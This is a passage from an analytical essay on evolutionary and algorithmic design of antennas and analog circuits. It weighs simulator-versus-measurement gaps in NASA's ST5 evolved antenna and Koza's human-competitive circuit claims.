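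A third Yagi, the feed for the Arecibo telescope, had a harder requirement. Radio and television towers surrounded the telescope, so radiation to the sides and back had to be at least 25 dB below the main beam, especially between 223 and 243 MHz. The simulated antenna met this requirement throughout that band, but Linden's one-sixth-scale model missed it by up to 2 dB at 5 of the 13 frequencies he measured there.

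Such weak radiation is difficult to measure because even a faint stray reflection can shift the reading. Suppose the true level is 27.5 dB below the main beam and a reflection is 40 dB below the main beam, or a ten-thousandth of its power. Their amplitudes are 0.042 and 0.010 of the main beam's. The two waves combine to 0.052 (−25.6 dB) if they arrive in step and 0.032 (−29.8 dB) if they arrive exactly out of step, so the reading can be off by about 2 dB in either direction. Fabrication could also explain the shortfall, since an error of 0.5 mm on the small model corresponds to 3 mm at full size. Linden described the measured and simulated patterns as comparable and did not separate these causes.

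### The crooked wires and the metal plate

The seven-wire antenna had the largest discrepancy. Its measured gain rippled by about 5 dB in a slice where NEC2 had predicted about 1 dB. In this case, Linden traced the cause to the edges of the metal plate.

Some of the wave travels along the plate and radiates from an edge, so a distant receiver picks it up along with the direct wave. The edge is 0.6 m, or 3.2 wavelengths, from the antenna. The edge wave reaches a receiver on the horizon on that side at the same time as the direct wave, but it reaches a receiver straight overhead 3.2 wavelengths behind. Between these two directions, the waves go in and out of phase about three times, so the gain rises and falls.

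The edge wave need not be strong. If its amplitude is a fraction r of the direct wave's, the ripple from peak to trough is

20 log₁₀[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which gives 5 dB for r = 0.28. An edge wave with 8% of the direct wave's power is enough.

In Linden's second simulation, which used a finite plate, the ripples fell in nearly the right places but were larger than the measured ones. He attributed the difference in size to approximations of the test conditions. The crooked wires were the same in both simulations, so the plate accounts for the change. The monopole, which had a quite different shape, also showed ripples when he measured it over a plate of that size. A fault peculiar to crooked wires would not explain the monopole's ripples.

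The idealized ground was therefore the main cause of the difference, and there is no sign that the search exploited a fault in NEC2. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only one slice of the pattern and only relative gain.

The better model was too slow to use in the search. NEC2 has to represent a plate as a grid of wires, which should be no more than a tenth of a wavelength apart, or about 19 mm, according to Linden's list of rules. A plate 1.2 m square then needs 64 squares on a side and about 8,300 segments, compared with about 40 for the antenna itself. Linden's rule is that running time grows with the square of the number of segments, so the larger model takes some 40,000 times as long. Each simulation would take about a day instead of two seconds, which is consistent with the 24 hours or more that he reported. A search of 9,000 such simulations would have taken about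 25 years on one computer, while simulating only ten finalists would have taken about ten days.

Leaving out the surroundings can also make a design look worse than it is. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Quadrifilar Helical and Yagi-Uda Antennas*, Lohn, Kraus and colleagues evolved their own Yagi for Arecibo without a metal plate, again to save time. When they replaced the rear rod with a simulated plate 1.17 m square, the gain at the centre frequency rose from 10.58 to 12.52 dB. If built over a plate, that antenna would probably have had more gain than the original simulation predicted.

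In the same work, they evolved an alternative to a helical antenna on NASA's Mars Odyssey spacecraft. Every simulation included a rough model of the surroundings, including a large aluminium fuel tank next to the antenna. For comparison, they also simulated the spacecraft's actual antenna and obtained a VSWR between 77 and 104. At 77, about 95% of the power is reflected, which suggests that their model of the actual antenna was wrong or omitted a matching circuit. They called the model imprecise and were seeking better specifications. Until they had them, the evolved antenna's advantage in simulation was weak evidence that it was better.

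### Bringing hardware into the search

Researchers can also start measuring before the search has finished. They call evolution in software "extrinsic" and evolution on physical hardware "intrinsic". Mobility Engineering's *Mixtrinsic Evolutionary Synthesis of Electronic Circuits* (2002) describes a method that uses both. Stoica and colleagues had tried it on the AND gate that passed in SPICE but failed on their programmable chip.

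In the combined version, one of two tested, every candidate runs both in SPICE and on the chip, and its fitness is the average of the two scores. A circuit that scores 1.0 in SPICE and 0.2 on the chip gets 0.6, so it loses to one that scores 0.7 on both. A very large false score in SPICE could still raise the average enough to win, so taking the lower of the two scores would be safer.

The complementary version sends each candidate at random to either SPICE or the chip, with a 50% chance of each in the experiment. This needs only one test per candidate, but a circuit that works only in SPICE can survive for a while by luck. If the program draws again in every generation, a circuit has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of avoiding the chip five times in a row. If only one candidate in ten went to the chip, the chance would be 59%.

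Stoica and colleagues ran each version five times, with 30 circuits over 30 generations. They then tested the six best circuits from the last generation in simulation and in hardware, and the responses were similar every time. The experiment covers one simple gate, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. If a circuit passes both tests, engineers can also use SPICE to study how it behaves outside the tested conditions.

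They also reversed the method, rewarding circuits that scored high on the chip and low in SPICE. Preliminary runs produced circuits that worked on the chip but not in the simulation. This is direct evidence that selection can find where a simulator and the hardware differ, at least when the score rewards that difference.

The method requires hardware that a program can reconfigure quickly, and some candidate designs may damage that hardware. For circuits that need a new chip for every design, Stoica and colleagues later described mixing several software models instead, such as ones that differ in level of detail or manufacturing process. This protects against errors that the models do not share.

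Antennas can also be reconfigurable, with switches that connect and disconnect pieces of metal. A string of bits sets the antenna's shape, and the program can score each shape by the signal the antenna receives. *In-situ evolution of a reconfigurable antenna* (Linden, 2001) describes using an evolutionary algorithm in this way to improve reception in real surroundings, without a simulator or a carefully controlled test range. *In-situ evolution of an antenna array with hardware fault recovery* (Becker, Lohn and Linden, 2014) reports tests of algorithms that adjusted an array of three programmable antennas in a chamber until its measured pattern had weak reception in the chosen directions. The tests also covered recovery from a hardware fault.

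Scoring on hardware removes the simulator's errors but not errors in the fitness function. Microwave Journal's *Experimental Adaptive Nulling with a Genetic Algorithm* describes a search that adjusts an antenna array to block interference and scores each setting by the array's measured output power. Low power is a proxy for low interference, but blocking the wanted signal would also lower the power. The search was therefore restricted to changing the least significant bits of the settings, because changes that small cannot cancel the main beam.

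### Algorithm-designed hardware measured in 2026

Recent work often builds antennas and circuits from pixels, small squares that are either metal or empty. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) uses a 15 × 15 grid, which allows 2²²⁵ layouts, for the part that joins the outputs of an amplifier's two branches. A field solver is too slow to evaluate so many, so a neural network, trained on about 75,000 simulated layouts expanded to 600,000 samples, predicts how a layout will behave in less than a millisecond. A genetic algorithm uses these predictions to search for a design. The search can exploit the network's errors as well as the solver's, so the physical test has to check for both.

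*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports measurements of a built amplifier, which delivered 44 dBm (about 25 W) to within 0.3 dB from 1.9 to 2.5 GHz. Its efficiency was 51–63% at peak and 48–54% at a quarter of full power. These measurements show that the amplifier works over a wide band, but determining its reality gap requires comparing them with the simulated values at the same frequencies.

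*Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) uses a neural network that can propose several antenna layouts for one specification. Three of the built antennas were designed for 6 GHz, and their radiation patterns were measured in a chamber at 6.01, 5.99 and 6.02 GHz, all within 0.4% of the target. The measured patterns generally followed the simulated ones.

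*Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (2026) compares simulated and measured reflection for six antennas. The goal was −10 dB, meaning no more than a tenth of the power reflects, and two of the six slightly missed it when measured. The researchers measured the radiation patterns outside an anechoic chamber and used software to correct for the surroundings, so differences between the simulated and measured patterns could easily come from the test. Reflection depends much less on the surroundings, so fabrication or the simulated model is more likely to explain the two near misses.

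## NASA's Space Technology 5 antenna from specification to flight

In March 2006, NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites weighing about 25 kg each, to test new spacecraft hardware. Each satellite carried a radio antenna whose shape was found by an evolutionary search in the NEC4 simulator. According to *Space Technology 5*, a mission report by Carlisle and Webb of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, these antennas were the first evolved hardware to fly in space. The designers guarded against simulation errors at several stages, but they published few of the comparisons that would show how well these precautions worked.

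### The requirements

Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the first version of the antenna. At that time, NASA planned to send the satellites into a long elliptical orbit reaching about 35,000 km above Earth, from which they would communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. The main requirements were:

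| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| VSWR | Below 1.2 at the transmit frequency, below 1.5 at the receive frequency |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic from 40° to 80°, all the way round |
| Size | Less than 15.24 cm in height and in diameter |
| Mass | Less than 165 g |

The angles start from the antenna's axis, so 0° points straight out from the satellite's deck and 90° points along it.

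The required gain of 0 dBic is modest, since it equals that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The band from 40° to 80° covers about 30% of all directions, so an antenna that spreads power evenly across the band needs to send only about 30% of its power there. It was difficult to achieve this even coverage with a circularly polarized wave at two frequencies 16% apart, while reflecting less than 1% of the power at the transmit frequency.

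The mission also had a "desired" pattern, which called for more gain close to the deck: 0 dBic at 40°, 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°. The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix for this pattern. In this type of antenna, four wires twist around a common axis. The contractor's antenna did not strictly meet the required pattern, but the mission's managers accepted it. Lohn and Linden's group worked independently of the contractor and aimed for the required pattern.

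### Two encodings for one arm

Lohn and colleagues decided in advance, based on their experience with wire antennas, that the antenna would have four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next. The algorithm therefore had to describe only one arm. They ran two searches with different encodings.

In the first encoding, each arm is a small program in the style of the drawing language LOGO. The command *forward* adds a wire of a given length and radius and moves to its far end. Three *rotate* commands change the direction of the next wire. Construction starts at the top of a vertical feed wire 4 mm long. For example, a rotation of 0.524 radians followed by *forward(1.0, 0.032)* turns by 30° and adds a wire 1 cm long with a radius of 0.32 mm. The commands form a tree, and the arm branches wherever the tree does. The best program contained sequences of up to a dozen rotations where two would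 have set the same direction.

One arm had to stay within a quarter of the space around the axis, and the program copied it into the other three quarters. This rule was meant to make the antenna symmetrical, but it also stopped the arms from crossing each other, which NEC can simulate wrongly. Two branches of the same arm could still cross, and Lohn and colleagues describe no check for crossed wires, very short wires or sharp bends. Such a check would have been useful because, for wire of this thickness at 8,470 MHz, NEC's rules on segment length leave little margin near a bend.

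The second encoding lists the coordinates of the wire ends as real numbers and does not allow branches. An arm of four wires takes twelve numbers. This search used a population of 50, kept half of it from one generation to the next, and ran for at most 100 generations, so one run tried at most about 2,500 designs. The TDRS-C search allowed 25 million simulations, and a smaller search has fewer chances to come across a rare simulator fault.

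The branching search used a population of 200. A NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews said the initial design process took about ten hours, but NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, a page on the mission's website, describes an algorithm running for days on a supercomputer.

### A score with a safety margin

The branching search minimized a product of three terms:

F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

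NEC4 calculated the gain every 5° from 40° to 90° and all the way round, which makes 792 directions. Wherever the gain was below 0.5 dBic, the shortfall raised the gain term:

gain term = 1 + 0.1 × Σ (0.5 − gain)

The outlier term started at 1 and rose by 0.1 for every direction with a gain below 0.01 dBic, almost exactly the required minimum. Suppose one antenna has a gain of 0.3 dBic in ten directions and meets the target everywhere else. Its gain term is 1.2 and its outlier term is 1, so their product is 1.2. A second antenna misses the target in only one direction, where its gain is −1 dBic. Its terms are 1.15 and 1.1, so their product is 1.265. The second antenna scores worse because its gain falls below the required minimum in that direction, while the first has only lost part of its margin above the minimum.

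Lohn and colleagues set the gain target at 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to leave room for simulation errors. This margin of 0.5 dB, about 12% in power, is twice the margin in decibels used for TDRS-C, but some known errors are larger. For example, in Cebik's model of a dipole two rod diameters from an unpowered rod, the gain NEC computed was 1.1 dB too high.

The VSWR term was the product of two adjusted values, one for each frequency. The adjusted transmit value was

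- 1.1 if the VSWR was below 1.1
- the VSWR itself between 1.1 and 1.15
- VSWR + 2 × (VSWR − 1.15) above 1.15

An antenna exactly at the limit of 1.2 therefore counted as 1.3. For the receive frequency, the steeper penalty began at 1.25, below the limit of 1.5.

Exceeding a target does not improve the score under these formulas, which limits how much a search can benefit from a simulator error. A false gain of 10 dB would help an antenna's score only until every direction reached 0.5 dBic. A false VSWR of −500, like those that could have dominated the score for the F-5 tail antenna, would count as 1.1. The formula would still score the antenna as perfectly acceptable at that frequency instead of rejecting the impossible value.

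The non-branching search used a simpler score, the sum of the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic between 40° and 80° at both frequencies. Reaching 3 dBic throughout that range would take about 59% of the antenna's power, so the target was demanding but physically possible. Because the score ignored VSWR, an antenna with a good pattern and a poor match could win. So could one whose false gain came from an error in the feed current, even if its impedance revealed the error.

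### Simulating manufacturing errors

In the branching search, the program simulated each candidate several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii. The candidate's fitness was its worst score, because Lohn and colleagues wanted a conservative estimate of how the built antenna would perform.

Taking the worst score among the altered copies also penalizes designs that score well only because of a simulation error at an exact angle or thickness, but it does not catch errors that persist over a wider range. Lohn and colleagues do not give the size of the changes or the number of copies, so there is no way to estimate which errors could have survived.

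The random changes did not include wire length. Wires 1% too long would shift the antenna's behaviour down by about 85 MHz at the transmit frequency. The search may still have provided some protection, because according to Lohn and colleagues, antennas evolved with random errors tended to work well over a broader range of frequencies than those evolved without them. They give no figures for this comparison.

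### From an infinite sheet to the satellite's deck

The satellite was 54.2 cm across, or 13 to 15 wavelengths at the two frequencies. Modeling its octagonal top in NEC as a grid of wires a tenth of a wavelength apart would take nearly 40,000 segments at the transmit frequency, compared with perhaps a hundred for the antenna. Lohn and colleagues therefore simulated every candidate over an infinite ground plane, which they found accurate enough to produce several good designs.

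The safety margin alone could not have covered the effects of a real deck. A wave from the deck's edge that arrives out of step with the direct wave lowers the gain by 0.5 dB even if it has only 0.3% of the direct wave's power. An edge wave with about 8% of that power would explain the ripples Linden measured over a metal plate.

Modelling the deck as an infinite sheet also causes errors in directions close to the deck. The horizontal part of the electric field is zero along a perfectly conducting sheet, so a wave travelling along it can't be circularly polarized, whatever the antenna's shape. The distant field above a finite deck doesn't have this restriction. The score included directions up to 90°, where this error is greatest, although the gain requirement ended at 80°.

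After the search, Lohn and colleagues analysed designs over a finite plane with the same size and shape as the satellite's top. This was the right way to check the search's main idealization, an infinite ground plane. They do not report how many designs failed, so it is unclear how often that idealization led the search to poor designs. They also name no simulator other than NEC4, so the check probably did not test how accurately NEC4 models the wires themselves.

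### What the chamber tests showed

Lohn and colleagues built and tested the best antenna from each search, ST5-3-10 from the branching search and ST5-4W-03 from the non-branching search. Their 2003 paper gives measurements only for ST5-3-10, which they tested in an anechoic chamber at Goddard. They report that it met the gain requirement and reached 2–4 dB over a wider range of angles than the helix. Its minimum gain fell steeply below 20°, where the original mission needed no coverage.

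The two evolved antennas performed very similarly, according to an abstract that Lohn, Hornby and Linden submitted for a 2004 award for human-competitive designs. This is mildly reassuring, because an error that depended on one encoding or one fitness function would probably not have affected both. But both searches used NEC4 simulations with an infinite ground plane, so they could have shared other errors.

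The results for VSWR are less clear. Lohn and colleagues report that ST5-3-10's measured VSWR was slightly higher than the requirements allowed, yet they call the antenna "100% compliant" and write that the chamber test confirmed this. They attribute the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the antenna would meet the limits after proper matching.

A mismatch in the equipment is plausible because the limits are tight. Suppose the antenna's true VSWR at the transmit frequency was 1.15, and an adaptor in the cable had a VSWR of 1.1. The instrument would read about 1.27, over the limit of 1.2, if the two reflections arrived in step, and about 1.05 if they arrived exactly out of step. The same adaptor could therefore make a good antenna fail or a bad one pass. Engineers normally correct for the equipment's reflections by measuring loads of known impedance in the same set-up.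 Lohn and colleagues report no corrected measurement.

The excess could also have had other causes. Linden and colleagues later wrote that they had difficulty making branching antennas precisely enough, and small errors near the feed can change the impedance with little effect on the pattern. NEC4 could also have miscalculated the impedance, which is harder to calculate accurately than the pattern. The 2003 paper mentions that the flight antenna might use a simple transmission line for matching, although simulations suggested that small changes at the feed point would make this unnecessary. Both remedies would change the antenna or its connection, so the test equipment may not have been the only cause.

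Slightly exceeding the VSWR limit would have made almost no practical difference. An antenna with a VSWR of 1.3 reflects 1.7% of the power fed to it, compared with 0.8% at the limit of 1.2. But it would have meant that the antenna did not fully comply with the specification. Measurements support the claim of compliance for gain, but for VSWR the claim rested on a prediction.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

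While the first evolved antenna was in flight-qualification testing, the mission's orbit changed. The satellites would now pass over the poles, at heights between about 300 and 4,500 km. The gain requirement from 40° to 80° remained, but the antenna now also needed at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, from 0° to 40°.

ST5-3-10 could not meet this requirement because of its symmetry. A receiver directly above the antenna picks up only the radiation from horizontal currents, since a vertical current does not radiate along its own direction. In an antenna with four identical arms and one central feed, every horizontal current has an equal and opposite one in the arm across from it. Their fields cancel straight overhead, so the antenna radiates no power in that direction, whatever shape the four arms share.

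Linden and colleagues therefore restricted the new search to antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because they had found them difficult to make. This also helped the simulation, since an unbranched wire has no junctions where several wires might overlap at sharp angles.

A single arm is lopsided, however, and each satellite spun at about 40 revolutions per minute. If the gain varied around the axis, the signal at the ground station would rise and fall every 1.5 seconds. Linden and colleagues replaced the outlier term with one based on the standard deviation of the gain around the axis at each angle. They kept the VSWR term and gave the gain term separate targets and weights:

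| Angle from the axis | Required gain | Target | Steeper penalty below | Weight, receive | Weight, transmit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35° | −5 dBic | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40–80° | 0 dBic | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 1.0 | 3.0–4.0 |
| 85–90° | None | −3 dBic | −5 dBic | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Before weighting, the penalty was one point for each decibel below the target and three points for each decibel below the steeper threshold. A transmit gain of −1 dBic at 70°, where the weight was 4, therefore received a penalty of (2 + 3) × 4 = 20 points. The same gain straight overhead at the receive frequency received only 0.5 points.

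The margin between 40° and 80° was now 2 dB, four times that of the first branching search. Nearer the axis, the target was 7 dB above the requirement, but the low weights meant that reaching it improved the fitness score little. Carlisle and Webb write that the new antenna was designed to maximize gain straight overhead for the ground station at McMurdo in Antarctica. The fitness function does not match that description, because it gave by far the most weight to the band from 40° to 80° and no additional reward for gain above 2 dBic.

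*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the work, states that the group designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month of the change. The mission team approved one of them, ST5-33-142-7. According to Linden and colleagues, tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the revised requirements. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and NASA planned to shut them down on 30 June, after their 90-day mission.

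### Comparing the evolved antenna with the helix

Carlisle and Webb report that each satellite flew with both designs, a helix facing south and an evolved antenna facing north, and a splitter that divided power between them. The helix kept the beam shape that the contractor had developed for the original orbit.

Linden and colleagues compared three pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite:

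| Antennas on the mock-up | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

Each satellite carried one antenna of each kind, so the 93% figure does not apply to any satellite that flew. The 80% figure may not apply to the flight antenna either, because the antenna paired with a helix in the measured patterns that accompany the comparison is ST5-104.33, not ST5-33-142-7.

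Linden and colleagues do not define "efficiency". For antennas, it usually means the fraction of supplied power that is radiated, but the three figures do not fit that meaning if each antenna receives half the power, because a pair's efficiency would then be the average of its two antennas' efficiencies. Since two helices reach 38% and two evolved antennas reach 93%, a mixed pair should reach about 66%, and no more than 69% even if the evolved antenna were lossless.

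The reported 80% therefore needs another explanation. The splitter may have sent more power to the better-matched antenna, or the figure may measure something else, such as how well a pair covered the required directions. The helix may well have lost more power, since Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antenna was significantly more efficient and that the helix's ground plane contained a matching network. But these figures don't show that replacing one helix more than doubled the power the satellites radiated.

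The savings in labour are also uncertain. Lohn and colleagues estimated that designing and building a first prototype took three person-months for ST5-3-10 and five for the helix. They do not break down either total, so it is unclear how much of the work on their software they counted. The comparison covers only one antenna of each kind, and the two teams were aiming for different gain patterns.

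The speed of the redesign is stronger evidence for the method, because the group could reuse its software when the requirements changed. Carlisle and Webb, reporting on the whole mission, considered the quick and inexpensive redesign the evolved antenna's most significant advantage. They also described the antenna as easier to build reliably than the helix, but that description doesn't fit ST5-3-10, which Lohn and colleagues said was slightly difficult to make without machines for bending and soldering the wires.

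The group's descriptions of its results became more favourable over time. In a 2004 abstract, it called the first two evolved antennas comparable in performance to the helix. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, wrote that both had outperformed it. Which description is right depends on the pattern used to compare the antennas, because the group designed the evolved antennas for the required pattern, while the contractor had optimized the helix at the transmit frequency for high gain between about 75° and 90°.

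Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas were used extensively during the mission and "performed very well". This shows that the antennas survived launch and worked in orbit, but it is weak evidence that NEC4's predictions were accurate. A radio link normally has some power to spare, so it can work even if an antenna's gain is a decibel or two lower than predicted. Carlisle and Webb report no measurements of the antennas' gain in orbit.

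### Whether the safeguards prevented an exploit

There is no evidence that any of the safeguards prevented simulator exploitation. To show that one did, the group would have had to repeat the search without it and confirm, with a better simulation or a measurement, that the winning antenna scored well because of an error in NEC4. The published accounts describe no such antenna. The reported benefit of random manufacturing errors was a wider frequency range, which could arise without any error in the simulator.

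The finite-plane check might have rejected designs that performed well in simulations with an infinite plane. Such failures would have shown that the infinite plane was too idealized, but not necessarily that the search had exploited it.

The accounts of the ST5 work do not report a convergence test, an average gain test or a check with an independent solver. Linden and Lohn used a second solver, WIPL-D, in their later work on TDRS-C. For ST5, the main independent evidence came from chamber measurements. They supported the predicted gain of ST5-3-10 but showed a VSWR above the limits, a discrepancy that the group explained but did not resolve in its 2003 paper.

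## Judging claims that evolved circuits match human inventions

Lohn, Hornby and Linden claimed that their antennas were "human-competitive" when they entered them for a 2004 award. John Koza uses this label for an automatically produced result that meets one of a fixed list of criteria, such as matching a patented invention. Many of the results he counts as human-competitive are analog circuits. Analog designers have questioned how well the label indicates usefulness, because the criteria mostly concern novelty and difficulty, and a circuit can meet most of them without being built.

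### What the label requires

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, gives eight criteria, of which a result has to meet only one. They are shortened here:

| Criterion | What would satisfy it for a simulated circuit |
|---|---|
| A. Patented in the past, an improvement on a patent, or patentable today | The same circuit, a better one, or a new and useful one |
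| B. At least equal to a result that a scientific journal published as new | Equal performance in simulation |
| C. At least equal to an entry in a database kept by an international panel of experts | Whatever the panel demands |
| D. Publishable as a new scientific result, however it was produced | Reviewers who accept simulations |
| E. At least equal to the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | A simulated comparison, if experts accept it |
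| F. At least equal to something considered an achievement when first discovered | The same function as a historic circuit |
| G. Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | A simulated solution, if that counts as solving it |
| H. Wins or holds its own in a regulated competition with human contestants | Whatever the rules demand |

None of the criteria mentions a working physical circuit. C and H are the only ones under which someone could have to build it, and only if the panel or the organisers insisted. A patent doesn't show that the circuit was built either, because applicants in the United States have to explain how to make and use an invention but don't have to make it.

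Most of the criteria rely on the judgement of outsiders, such as patent examiners or journal reviewers, instead of the researcher's own opinion, which guards against exaggeration. But if an evolved circuit qualifies by matching an old patent, the examiner assessed the human inventor's circuit, not the evolved one.

The Humies, annual awards for human-competitive results, began in 2004 and used the same eight criteria until 2026. The judges did not accept every claim. The Humies list for 2004 includes a bronze award for Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but marks at least five other entries "Not Human-Competitive".

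In 2026 the organisers replaced the eight criteria with four. According to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page, a result now has to be patentable as a new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result, beat the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem, or win a regulated competition. Matching an old patent is no longer enough, but the rules still don't require hardware. None of the medals from 2024 to 2026 went to an analog circuit or an antenna.

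### The patent comparisons

Koza, Jones and colleagues write in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that genetic programming had by then produced designs that infringed, improved on or duplicated in a new way 21 previously patented inventions. Six of these were analog circuits patented after 2000, and the others included controllers and mathematical algorithms. The group had also applied for patents on two new controllers. In 2010, Koza counted 76 human-competitive results from many research groups and fields. Kannappan and colleagues, who studied a decade of Humies winners, cite a survey with 28 patent-related results.

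"Infringed" and "duplicated" have very different implications for whether a circuit will work. A circuit infringes a patent if it contains every element of one of the patent's claims. In 1996, for example, Koza and three colleagues evolved filters with the ladder structure that George Campbell had patented in 1917. In a low-pass ladder, the signal passes through a row of inductors, with a capacitor to ground between one inductor and the next. As the frequency rises, the inductors block more of the signal and the capacitors divert more of it to ground. Engineers have built such filters for a century, so finding this structure in an evolved circuit is good evidence that the circuit is practical, though it doesn't settle matters such as the resistance of the coils.

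According to Koza, most of the results that duplicated a patented function were new solutions that did not infringe. In those cases the patent is evidence that the function was worth having and that finding a circuit for it took some invention, but not that the new circuit works. The more original an evolved circuit is, the less evidence its match with a patent provides that an engineer could build it.

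For some circuits, there is no specific patent to compare. Koza lists only "numerous patents" for an amplifier with a gain of 96 dB, an electronic thermometer, a voltage reference, and a set of circuits that compute squares, cubes and roots.

When researchers do compare performance, they usually use a simulator, which favours the evolved circuit. In Sapargaliyev's comparison of cubing circuits, for example, the two evolved designs had much smaller errors than the patented one. A search had selected the evolved circuits for scoring well on simulated tests of this kind, so their scores probably overstate their real performance. Nobody had selected the patented circuit that way, and its designers may have accepted a larger error in return for something the test didn't measure, such as tolerance of mismatched transistors. Patents also often omit component values, so whoever makes the comparison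 must choose them.

Koza's group simulated its circuits in a modified version of SPICE. Each run usually started from a single wire in a fixed test circuit. A candidate was a tree of instructions for changing this wire, for instance by replacing it with a component, duplicating a component in series or parallel, or connecting it to a distant point. Two of the six recently patented circuits, a variable-capacitance circuit and one for testing voltage sources, contain repeated parts that an engineer would design once and copy. The group did not let the program reuse parts this way, so the program had to evolve each repetition separately.

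All 11 full runs on the six recent patents produced a satisfactory circuit, which supports a success rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence, although the count leaves out partial runs used for debugging. This is strong evidence that the search could meet the specifications in simulation, but it does not show how complete those specifications were. Earlier published work, including that of Koza's group, rarely scored a circuit on four or more quantities, whereas data sheets for commercial circuits typically specify more than a dozen.

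### The objections of analog designers

McConaghy and Gielen called the patent results a remarkable success for artificial intelligence. But they also reported in 2005 that nobody in industry was using genetic programming to design circuit topologies, and that engineers there would be very surprised to hear automated topology design called a success. Designers had heard claims about automatic analog synthesis since the late 1980s. Only a few of the dozens of techniques had reached industrial use, and none of those chose the topology, so designers assumed that any new method was missing something.

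Part of the objection is commercial. If a manufactured chip fails, the company has to revise the design and pay for new masks, a process called a respin. McConaghy and Gielen consider the delay in reaching the market even more damaging than the cost of the masks. An unfamiliar topology makes a respin more likely, so a design team has good reason to wait until others have tried it.

The technical objections start with manufacturing variation. Besides relying on ratios between components, human designers limit its effects in several other ways. One is to generate a single reference current and copy it around the chip with matched transistors. Another is to have the circuit respond to the difference between two voltages, so that a disturbance affecting both cancels. A third is negative feedback, which returns a fraction b of an amplifier's output to its input and changes the gain from A to

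gain with feedback = A / (1 + A × b)

If A is 10,000 and b is 0.01, the gain is 99.0. If manufacturing variation reduces A by 20%, to 8,000, the gain falls only to 98.8. A circuit without feedback could also have a gain of 99, but the same variation would reduce it to 79. In a nominal simulation the two circuits look equally good, and the one without feedback needs fewer parts.

Human designers also intend each transistor to work in a particular operating region, but McConaghy and Gielen point out that genetic programming involves no such assumption. They acknowledge one advantage, that evolved circuits often have to match a whole waveform, which is a stronger test of performance than the usual optimization tools applied.

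Layout is another problem. An experienced designer anticipates much of the stray capacitance that the wiring will add. Koza's group did evolve some circuits together with their layouts, with the program choosing where each component and wire would go. According to McConaghy and Gielen, this took about 30 times as long, and the program did not extract the stray capacitances and resistances from the layout before simulating the circuit. The layouts therefore showed that the parts could be placed and connected, but not how the wiring would affect performance.

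McConaghy and Gielen also want an evolved circuit to come with an explanation and formulas for its behaviour. Genetic programming might help provide these. They used it to derive equations for a human-designed amplifier from SPICE simulations, and the equations for six performance measures had errors below 10%, but they did not try it on an evolved topology.

The sharpest disagreement concerns computing power. Koza and colleagues show that as their computers became 13,900 times faster between 1987 and 2002, their results progressed from toy problems to patented inventions. They expected this progress to continue. McConaghy and Gielen reply that each new generation of chips also needs more elaborate simulation. Their example is electrical noise that spreads through the silicon under the circuit. Modeling it took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 minutes of processor time, compared with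 the one minute they had assumed for an ordinary test. They estimated that a thorough search would take 152 years, without including this noise modeling.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Koza's group improved its methods as well as its computers, so faster hardware can't explain all of the progress. The 152-year figure assumes that the program tests all 100 million candidates thoroughly, whereas later programs avoided most of that work by rejecting poor candidates early. McConaghy and Gielen also thought that better algorithms could make the problem manageable. They don't name any patent-matching circuit that failed when someone built it. They argue instead that the published tests left out most of the usual causes of chip failure.

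### Koza's reply and the 40 dB amplifier

Koza and colleagues largely agreed with this criticism. Their conference slides, *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004), list three things their earlier work had not considered: the many simultaneous requirements of real designs, extreme operating conditions, and layout with its stray effects.

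They had deliberately withheld elementary knowledge about circuits, an approach they called "clean hands". If an engineer had supplied half of each design, critics could have credited the engineer with the result. So the program did not remove circuits that drew enormous currents, or even those with no connection to the input, output or power supply. Component values could span about ten orders of magnitude, although practical designs need only about three. The group conceded this approach was "entirely irrelevant" to an engineer who wants a working circuit.

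The reply is convincing about credit. It also confirms that the patent results were not meant to show practicality, and the group was optimistic that adding the missing knowledge would help. The slides reproduce figures from Thanwa Sripramong's thesis that support this optimism. A run without a library of useful subcircuits was still unfinished after 2 million evaluations, while three runs with the library took between 80,000 and 95,000. The comparison is rough because the run without the library used a population twice as large.

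The group then tried to evolve an amplifier by something closer to industrial standards, a problem McConaghy had suggested. The model was the LM124, a commercial amplifier with a gain of 100 dB (a factor of 100,000), but the published work concerns an easier target of 40 dB (a factor of 100). This time the group supplied a fixed input stage, a standard arrangement of four transistors. It also penalized circuits that drew too much current or lacked a necessary connection, and let the program insert useful pairs of transistors as single units.

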